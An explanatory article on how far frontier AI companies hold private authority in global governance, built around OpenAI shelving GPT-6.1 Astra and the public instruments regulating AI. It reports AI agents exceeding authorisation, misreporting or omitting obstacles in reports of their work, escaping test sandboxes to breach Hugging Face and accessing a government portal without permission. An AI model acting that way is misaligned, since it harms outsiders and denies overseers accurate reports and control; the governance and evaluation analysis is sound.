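# Private authority of AI companies in global governance

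## The companies, their rules and the meaning of authority

Private authority is the ability of a non-state body to make rules that others accept and follow without compulsion. Scholars of international relations have applied the term to accounting boards, credit-rating agencies and forestry labels, and since about 2023 to the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies write the safety rules for their own products, sign commitments with governments and have technical abilities that most states lack. Their products and the effects of their decisions cross borders. Scholars and officials disagree about how much authority this gives the companies in world politics, over whom, and by what right.

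### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the GPT-6 Astra model it had released earlier that month. OpenAI had planned to launch the update in October in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report.

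The problem was the model's behaviour on long tasks with little supervision. In OpenAI's internal tests, it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools where that was unsafe, and misreported what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also described a trade-off: developers want a model that keeps going when a task gets hard but stops at the limits the user has set. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. None of the press accounts gives a figure for how often it failed in these ways, or for how often it could have done so and still passed.

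No public authority appears to have ordered OpenAI's delay. CBS News and the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) both attribute the decision to OpenAI and report no order, though neither quotes an explicit denial of one. In August OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and a White House official said that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The federal government by then offered to examine frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking classified (Chesterman, *Architecture Without an Architect*, 2026). President Trump was dismissing calls for anything stronger.

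Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a London law firm's monthly digest, reports that the cancellation prompted Trump to convene AI executives on 29 September. But the Associated Press and CBS News described that meeting as already scheduled when they reported OpenAI's announcement, so Fladgate probably has the order of events wrong. OpenAI may have had the meeting in mind when it made the announcement, but no report establishes that.

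Many people outside the company had a stake in the outcome. Subscribers and software firms lost a product they could have used. The makers of the coding agent Devin, for example, had built GPT-6 Astra into their product on the day it launched. People who had never bought anything also had a stake. Over the summer, two OpenAI models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 September, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. The reports do not connect GPT-6.1 Astra with either incident, but the incidents show that outsiders may be harmed when an agent exceeds its authorisation. Nothing in the reports suggests that any of these outsiders had a say in the standard OpenAI set.

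The Associated Press called the decision a delay, but OpenAI never released that version of the model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the system card (the safety document that OpenAI publishes alongside a model), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a system does what people intend), but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot tell from these results whether the company lowered its standard, because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and the scrapped version may have been much worse.

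### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to get one's way. OpenAI had power in this basic sense because it held the model and nobody else could use it without the company's consent. A carmaker that postpones a new car has the same kind of power.

A body has authority when others follow it because they accept its right, or its competence, to decide. A customer who could not get GPT-6.1 Astra had not deferred to OpenAI, because the model was not available to use. OpenAI would have authority if, for example, a business treated a model as safe because OpenAI had passed it, or a government left the judgement to OpenAI because it thought the developer knew best. Some people trusted AI companies in this way in September 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the Trump administration's AI adviser, held that the companies themselves should manage any safety risks. Others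 withheld that trust. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, asked for outside evaluators with permanent access to the companies.

Some of what looks like deference to the companies may exist only because nobody else can check their systems. If a capable public tester arrived, the companies could keep only the authority that rests on accepted competence.

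A partial test of this kind already exists. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own simulations and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches a target through software that the target relies on. The two tests measure different behaviour, so both results can be right, but a government that had only OpenAI's figure would have formed a more favourable view of GPT-6 Astra. AISI also depends on the developers' consent. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude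 Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model.

An institution is legitimate if it deserves to be followed. Political scientists also use "legitimacy" for people's *belief* that an institution deserves this, and that belief can be a source of authority. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging AI governance by both its procedures and its outcomes, with democracy and justice as the standards. Judged by outcome, OpenAI did fairly well in this episode, because it withheld a model that misled its users even while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. The procedure is harder to defend, because the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so one can approve of the decision and still think someone else should have made it.

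A company deciding about its own product is arguably not governing anybody. Tallberg and colleagues reserve the term "global governance" for regulatory processes beyond the nation-state. Non-state actors can take part in these processes, but a single product decision would not qualify. Release decisions come closer to governing when developers make them under published, standing rules that other companies and governments rely on. How far this has happened differs from one kind of rule to another.

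### Which companies, and what they write

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability currently available. Those in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and the best-known European one is Mistral AI in Paris. The category has no sharp boundary, and its members change as the technology does. Other companies supply the developers, most importantly the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon. Chesterman identifies computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment as the field's chokepoints, and finds that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control all of them.

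The closest thing to a rule that these companies write is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts capabilities into levels such as "High" and "Critical". GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security holes and work out an attack without step-by-step human help. OpenAI responded with extra safeguards, including the ability to make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. Part of the framework also covers work inside the company, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. A company can also weaken its own policy. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but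 withdrew that promise in February 2026.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. It can bind even a state, as the US Department of Defense found in early 2026 when Anthropic asked it not to use the company's model, Claude, for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

AI companies decide whether to release a model, when, and to whom. GPT-6 Astra, for example, went first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers.

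### The instruments

The number of public rules on AI is also growing. The political scientist Stephen Krasner defined a *regime* in international relations as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area. Trade has a regime centred on the World Trade Organization, whereas AI has what Tallberg and colleagues call a *regime complex*, a patchwork of overlapping arrangements with no clear centre or hierarchy. They cite an inventory by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, which lists 154 AI initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations.

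In 2023 they judged this patchwork to be "primarily public in nature". Three years later, Chesterman argues that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Both can be true, since public bodies can write most of the documents while companies make most of the decisions. State participation is also limited. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none.

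Most of the instruments are soft law, which means that no court enforces them as such. Some are voluntary codes that companies sign at the invitation of a government or an international body. The wording can also differ between states and companies. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states *committed* to bring their digital legislation into line with international law, but only *called on* technology companies to respect human rights.

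| Date | Instrument | Written or issued by | Signatories | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government, with the companies | Seven US companies at first | No |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | None | No |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | None at adoption | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit | 28 states and the EU | No |
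| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | None | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | None | No |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | EU institutions | None (legislation) | Yes |
| September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | States and the EU | Yes, for parties once in force |
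| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN member states | None (adopted at the UN) | No |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI safety commitments | AI Industry Alliance of China | 17 Chinese companies | No |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Experts appointed by the European Commission | AI companies | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State legislature | None (legislation) | Yes |
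| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | State legislature | None (legislation) | Yes, from January 2027 |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House | President Trump and six companies | No |
| Autumn 2026 | Paris Call of 2026, on AI safety and security | Its signatories | States and companies | No |

### Four positions

No government is known to have objected to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is unclear who would have won a dispute. People with quite different views of corporate authority can explain the episode.

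Some argue that states remain in charge and that companies are rule-takers, deciding only what governments leave to them. On this view, OpenAI is free to act because the US government has chosen not to regulate it. That government restricts exports of advanced chips, and Congress could require a licence to release a model.

Others regard companies as co-governors, which make and administer the rules together with states. They emphasize the contact between company and government around the decision. OpenAI kept the White House informed in August, public bodies test models by agreement, and the company contributes knowledge that officials do not have.

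A more suspicious view is that companies capture the rules, bending them away from the public interest and towards their own. Its supporters can point out that the announcement came a day before the White House meeting, and that a company's visible restraint strengthens the argument that legislation is unnecessary. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern that month. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety, and Ferguson warned that this could look like "moat digging", the use of rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI did give up a product for seven weeks in a fiercely competitive market, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone, although seven weeks may be a small sacrifice for avoiding a statute.

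Another view is that the largest companies are powers in their own right, able to deal with states roughly as equals. On this view, it is striking that one company settled, apparently by itself, a question that mattered in Canberra as well as in Washington. Chesterman's term for such companies, "silicon sovereigns", suggests this view, but he also insists that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves.

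## The case that states remain in charge

Companies are rule-takers, on this argument, because they cannot operate without territory, courts, chips and contracts. States control all of these, so a private rule lasts only as long as powerful states tolerate it. In her 2026 law-review article *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Kristina Daugirdas argues that corporations and algorithms have not become the new sovereigns. Her claim is about who actually decides, not just who holds the formal title.

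### What the companies need

AI companies need government permits to build data centres and connect them to the grid. They exist as legal persons because states register them. Courts enforce their agreements with customers and investors and protect their trade secrets, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Their chips come through a concentrated supply chain, in which Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the US government already restricts where the best ones may go. A company unhappy with the state where it is headquartered could move, but only to another state, and it would still want to sell in the markets it had left.

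Few states have this power over AI companies, however. The United States and China host most of the companies, and the European Union has a market that the companies want. Moldova and Kenya also have courts and territory, but a developer can do without operating in either country. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes the choice other countries face. They can adopt foreign frontier systems and accept that the states controlling those systems may withhold access, or they can limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies avoid this choice by pooling their computing power, energy, talent and data. The claim that states remain in charge may therefore be true of the United States, but it describes very little of what Kenya's government can do.

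### Great powers and chokepoints

The political scientist Daniel Drezner had already built a theory on this inequality in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He defines great powers by the size of their home markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union. A foreign firm that wants to sell in such a market has to meet its standards, but the great power can usually do without any one foreign firm. If the great powers agree on what they want, they can let any body they choose run the rules, including a private one. If they disagree, they produce either rival standards or what Drezner calls sham standards, which governments endorse and nobody enforces.

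The internet was one of his cases. In 1998 the US government gave the management of domain names to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California, and European governments went along with it. The US Department of Commerce kept a supervisory role until 2016 through agreements with ICANN, even though ICANN looked like a private authority.

The great powers do not agree on AI regulation. The EU has a binding law for the most capable models, while the United States has a voluntary accord. Drezner's theory therefore predicts that no private standard will govern effectively across both markets. The safety frameworks are a possible counterexample, because several developers adopted them without an agreement between the great powers. A defender of Drezner could answer that no great power objected to the frameworks, or that they constrain the companies too little to count as effective governance.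 The frameworks would count against the theory only if they turn out to change what companies do.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how a state can use private networks to coerce others. Networks for payments, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), if it also has the laws and agencies to do so. One of the paper's main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative of banks that carries messages about cross-border payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

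The SWIFT case suggests that governments can still control a company on which the whole world depends. SWIFT was useful to Washington because banks depended on it. A model that runs on its developer's own servers could be useful in the same way, since the developer can cut off any customer and its home state can order it to do so. The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which users download and run themselves, because a government can forbid the next release but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

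### Reassertion

According to Daugirdas, the share of international organisations that gave private actors some form of access rose from 56% to more than 90% between 1990 and 2010, but the expansion of private actors' role "is often followed by reassertions of state authority".

Accounting is her clearest example. Professional associations from ten countries set up the International Accounting Standards Board, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. As governments gave these private rules legal force, critics increasingly objected that non-commercial interests had no place on the board. The standards board became a public-private hybrid under a Monitoring Board that states control.

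By 2012 the Gates Foundation was contributing more to the World Health Organization than any member state except the United States, and it earmarked nearly all of the money for projects it chose. Developing countries then led the adoption of a framework that regulates how the organisation deals with private bodies.

China both promoted and disciplined its companies. It passed laws in 2018 to encourage them to take part in international standard-setting, and by 2021 it held over 30% of the leadership positions on the International Telecommunication Union's technical committees. In 2021 it cracked down on its digital platforms, wiping out about a trillion dollars of their market value.

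Daugirdas selected these cases and does not count the private rule-makers that governments left alone, so her "often" is not a measured rate. The outcomes also differ. The accounting board still writes the standards, and the Gates Foundation still funds the WHO, so both could equally be examples of states and private bodies governing together. Only the Chinese crackdown, which targeted domestic companies, shows a state subduing companies outright.

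The "latent power to change course" that Daugirdas attributes to governments is also hard to test, because a defender of the theory can describe anything a company does as something the state has so far allowed. A testable version would have to predict who wins when a powerful state and a company openly clash, or at least whether the state's legal powers work when it uses them.

### Powers now in force

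The most explicit powers are European. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the versatile models that underlie products such as chatbots and agents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal briefing, sets out how the Commission can escalate:

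- It can request documents and information from the provider under Article 91.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
- It can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
- Under Article 101 it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion.

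An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedural details, including the technical means a provider must use to give the Commission access to its model and how independent experts are selected (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes them as legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". For certain other AI systems,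 a simple request carries no duty to reply. For general-purpose models, however, Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine, so "binding" is probably right. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told reporters that all the companies had answered (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

On 6 November her officials went further with two of them, sending OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the Hugging Face breach and the summer's similar incidents. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said that investigations were "also possible", which suggests that none was formally open, although some outlets had been reporting one since October (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

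The Commission may also face a dispute over jurisdiction. Some lawyers hold that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the models in these incidents were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's response that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on that interpretation.

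In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In its summary *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. The FTC does not license models. Its deception cases often depend on whether a company kept its public promises, so a developer that broke its own published safety policy might face such a case. FTC chairman Ferguson is also a vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

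By early December 2026 neither the European Commission nor the FTC was known to have stopped a model. The US Commerce Department had done so in June, when it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. The department's action is strong evidence that a home state can stop a model when it wants to. Customers abroad had no such power, and two days later the European AI Forum complained in *NO SURPRISE, NO WAKE-UP CALL* (2026) that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine".

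### The September call for control

Other governments have tried to gain some control by acting together. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and access for qualified independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

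The Finnish list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined in between, since the statement was open to further signatures, or one of the counts may be wrong. The statement is the same document as the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the signatories of the Paris Call of 2026 cite among the foundations of their text. The title matches, and Stanciuc's report links to a Dutch government copy of the statement under that title.

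The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. By Drezner's reasoning, a text cannot produce working rules without the governments that have the most control over the developers, however many others endorse it. The United Kingdom, France and Japan did sign the Paris Call on 9 November, along with six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories committed themselves to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and to do so under those authorities' oversight. The companies thus accepted the role of rule-takers. But the declaration also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and neither the United States nor China signed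 it.

### Forbidding and judging

The case for state control also assumes that a government able to forbid a model can judge whether it should. Defenders seldom state this premise, and it is the weakest part of their case. Before the EU's powers took effect, the London think tank Chatham House found that regulators mostly depended on what developers reported or on access that developers granted voluntarily. The UK government gave its AI Security Institute £100 million for its first two years, which according to Chatham House is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

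Virkkunen's account of the summer incidents supports the same conclusion. The companies must report such incidents and had done so, but she said the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

One reply is that states can hire their own experts. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead adviser from Oxford (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a weakness that OpenAI's published figure did not reveal, so a public body with a small budget by industry standards can judge a frontier model once it has access. It does not need to match a developer's spending, because finding faults in a model costs far less than training one.

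States can also compel disclosure, as the EU now does. Chatham House's point that governments lack the legal authority to do so therefore no longer holds, at least in Europe. However, compelled disclosure cannot produce facts that the company never recorded.

A state can also ban AI systems outright. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). An official can recognise such an image without knowing how the model works, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether an agent will exceed its instructions. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities (Verdict's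 *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*). This is the company's account, but the order took effect whether or not the officials were right, so a state can impose a ban without judging the risk correctly. However, a government that often bans systems by mistake will damage its own industry, and one that fears such mistakes will tend to wait for the developer's advice.

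Liability avoids part of the problem, because a court can establish who caused a loss without having judged the model beforehand. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, made a similar argument when he criticised the September call. He said a global agreement would take years, whereas the EU and the US government could now enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws and hold developers liable, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). The threat might well make developers more careful, but a court can act only after the damage, and some of the harms these governments fear would be too large for any company to pay for.

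## The case that companies share in governing

Scholars who regard companies as co-governors start from the premise that effective rules need both the state's power to compel and companies' knowledge of the technology. A government may be able to ban a model but struggle to evaluate it, which gives it a reason to work with the company that built it. The theory behind this view predates ChatGPT by more than two decades.

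### Consent without coercion

Haufler, Porter and Cutler (1999) argued in *Private Authority and International Affairs* that governments were too often unwilling to intervene in global commerce and international organisations too often unable to govern it, and that firms were filling the gap by cooperating across borders on rules for themselves and others. In the most developed cases, this cooperation produced a "private regime", a set of formal and informal institutions that governs a whole economic issue area.

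Some of the cases in *Private Authority and International Affairs* concern firms that mostly governed themselves, such as those setting telecommunications standards. In others, one group made rules or judgements for another, as bond-rating agencies do for borrowers (both sets are reviewed in Buthe, *Governance through private authority*). AI safety frameworks don't fit neatly into either set. A framework binds only the developer that wrote it, but if the developer sets a threshold too high, outsiders such as Hugging Face may be harmed. A question that runs through the book is whether firms supply collective goods that governments fail to provide, or organise themselves to keep governments out of their business. Believers in co-governance think that AI companies supply at least some of these goods.

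Hall and Biersteker, in *The emergence of private authority in the international system* (2002), note that authority rests on uncoerced consent, which can come from apathy as well as from trust or persuasion. They distinguish three kinds of private authority: the *market authority* of firms, private standard-setters and markets themselves; the *moral authority* of campaigning groups and religious movements; and the "illicit" authority of mafias and mercenaries.

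States often help create market authority. Hall and Biersteker argue that a leader who announces that global markets leave no room for a different policy gives markets an authority they would otherwise lack. An official who says that only the developers understand frontier models does something similar for AI companies.

In *Who Governs the Globe?* (2010), Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell define authority as the ability to induce deference in others, and they divide it by its source:

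- Institutional authority comes from holding an office in an established organisation. The head of the EU's AI Office has it, but no AI company holds a comparable office in world politics.
- Delegated authority is on loan from someone who already has authority. The experts whom the European Commission appointed to write its code of practice had authority of this kind.
- Expert authority rests on specialised knowledge, and it is the companies' strongest claim.
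- Principled authority rests on service to a widely accepted cause. Anthropic appealed to it when it asked the US Department of Defense not to use Claude for lethal decisions.
- Capacity-based authority rests on perceived competence in getting things done. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers faster than any regulator could.

A company may have several of these kinds of authority at once, and one may weaken while another does not. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. This weakened its claim to principled authority, but its engineers knew as much as before.

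### Agents and entrepreneurs

These typologies describe private authority but don't predict when it will appear. The political scientist Jessica Green tried to predict this in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), a study of environmental rules. In her summary of the book for The Regulatory Review, she distinguishes *delegated* authority, which states transfer to a private body to act on their behalf, from *entrepreneurial* authority, which a private body builds for itself by writing rules and getting others to adopt them. It may do so through persuasion, pressure or material benefits. Walmart, for example, required suppliers to meet its sustainability standards or lose it as a customer.

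Green expects delegation to private agents when powerful states agree on what they want and a strong central institution, usually an international organisation, can screen and monitor those agents. When powerful states cannot agree and the central institution is weak or missing, she expects entrepreneurs to take on governing roles without delegation.

Climate policy supplied an example of each. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, let rich countries count emissions cuts they paid for in poorer ones. Large emitters, including the United States, Canada and Australia, wanted private firms to check the projects, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention was available to check the firms. States agreed to this delegation quickly and with little dispute. They disagreed much more about emissions trading in general, and the long negotiations left companies uncertain about future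 rules. Two non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took advantage of this uncertainty to write the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for measuring a company's emissions, which became the "gold standard" of corporate carbon accounting. By the time of Green's summary, more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index used private accounting standards to report their emissions.

Her data also count against the idea that private authority grows because states retreat. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, states delegated tasks to private bodies persistently but sparingly, and under careful control. Entrepreneurial authority grew fast only in the last two decades of her data, often alongside international law. The book's theoretical chapter, *A Theory of Private Authority*, treats expertise as a main reason actors consent to private rules, because experts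 can offer benefits to those who follow them.

For frontier AI, Green's theory predicts that private actors will act as entrepreneurs, making rules without states delegating that power to them. The great powers disagree about regulation, and the patchwork of governance that Tallberg and colleagues described in 2023 had no strong central institution, although bodies with universal membership, such as UNESCO, had taken initiatives. Three years later, the leaders of Norway and Finland were still asking UN members to explore a central institution.

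The prediction is roughly right. Anthropic wrote its safety framework without a mandate from any state, and other developers followed. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would write such frameworks.

However, entrepreneurial authority requires others to adopt the rules. Companies that use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol follow the same document, so an investor can compare their emissions. The AI developers, by contrast, copied the idea of a framework but wrote their own contents. OpenAI's "Critical" level therefore commits only OpenAI, and a government cannot assume that two developers' thresholds mark the same danger. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might eventually supply a common measure. Until then, a few companies are better described as having spread a format than as having established a private regime in Cutler, Haufler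 and Porter's sense.

The European Union provides a second test of Green's theory. The theory predicts delegation there because the members agreed on a law and set up an office able to oversee private agents. The Commission did delegate the drafting of the code of practice to independent experts, but most of those who chaired the work were academics, and the companies took part as interested parties. Green's theory explains what form private authority takes, but it does not imply that AI companies will be the ones who hold it.

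Two successes in one field give the theory only modest support, especially because the theory was applied to AI after the outcome, even though it was developed before. The first success also has a rival explanation. Developers may have written frameworks mainly to make legislation look unnecessary, and they might have done so even if the great powers had agreed.

### Who does what

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2010) maps such arrangements on a "governance triangle" with states, firms and NGOs at its corners. The closer a scheme is to a corner, the larger that group's share in running it. The triangle has seven zones: three in which one group dominates, three in which two groups share control, and a central one in which all three do. NGOs here include trade unions and socially responsible investors as well as campaigners.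 A developer's safety framework belongs in the firms' corner and the EU AI Act in the states' corner. The EU's code of practice lies between them, closer to the states.

Abbott and Snidal focus on situations in which each firm would gain by breaking a standard that the others keep. Technical standards are different, because a phone maker wants to use the same charging plug as everyone else, and wants it more as the plug spreads. But an AI developer that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs loses customers, however many companies have signed the same commitment. Voluntary thresholds therefore need someone to monitor companies and someone to punish violations. The punishment need not come from a court, since pressure from customers, campaigners or an industry association can make a rule compulsory in practice. Abbott and Snidal also want governments to do more to steer these private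 schemes, a role they call orchestration.

A companion chapter on the triangle divides regulation into five tasks: setting the agenda, negotiating the standard, implementing it, monitoring compliance and enforcing it. It argues that no single group is good at all five. Firms, for instance, have expertise and can change their own operations, but they lack independence. The grid below applies the tasks to dangerous-capability thresholds as they stood in early December 2026. METR, which appears in the grid, is a non-profit that tests AI models.

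| Task | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | The UK convened the Bletchley summit in 2023; Norway and Finland called for agreed thresholds in 2026 | Anthropic published a policy with thresholds in September 2023 | METR promoted the idea of such policies |
| Negotiation | The UK and South Korea obtained promises to set thresholds; experts appointed by the Commission wrote the EU code | Each developer sets its own thresholds | Groups commented on drafts of the EU code |
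| Implementation | Little direct role | Developers run the tests and build the safeguards | Little direct role |
| Monitoring | British and US institutes test by agreement; the EU can demand information and access | Developers publish their own results | METR and others test models when developers let them |
| Enforcement | The EU can fine a provider or restrict its model; California can seek penalties | Developers delay or withhold their own models | Publicity |

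Companies have a substantial part in every row of the grid, which supports the claim that they govern, but the evidence that they share in governing is weaker. It is weakest in the negotiation row, because sixteen companies promised governments that they would set thresholds but kept the power to decide where. The commitments asked them to consider outside views, including those of their home governments where appropriate. This is consultation rather than negotiation, because a company can hear those views and still choose the thresholds it prefers.

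States are strongest in enforcement, but most of their powers are new, and neither the EU nor California is known to have punished a developer for crossing a threshold. Civil society takes part mainly at the beginning, when it can suggest ideas, and in monitoring, where it depends on invitations.

### Testing by agreement

Companies and governments work together most closely on monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ their own specialists and examine models that private companies own. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

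Developers decide whether to give the institutes access to their models. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release. The British institute also relies on agreements. Neither has a general legal power to demand a model, so a company can decline, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

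Developers also influence how much a test can find by deciding which version of the model to provide, how early to provide it, and how much to explain about its safeguards. The two institutes' joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the safeguards. The institutes cautioned in their report that their time and resources were limited. A short test is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, because testers who find no dangerous ability may only have run out of time.

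Both the institutes and the developers publish test results. The institutes released their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so the public could not use the findings to object before the release. Developers summarise outside tests in their system cards, where they choose what to emphasise. An institute that is free to publish can correct a developer's account, as the British one did when it reported unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulation. This check has weakened in the United States, because the federal benchmarking that Chesterman describes is classified.

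The company decides whether to release a model. The institutes can warn it, perhaps persuasively, but they do not license the model. To stop a release, the US government has to use some other power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

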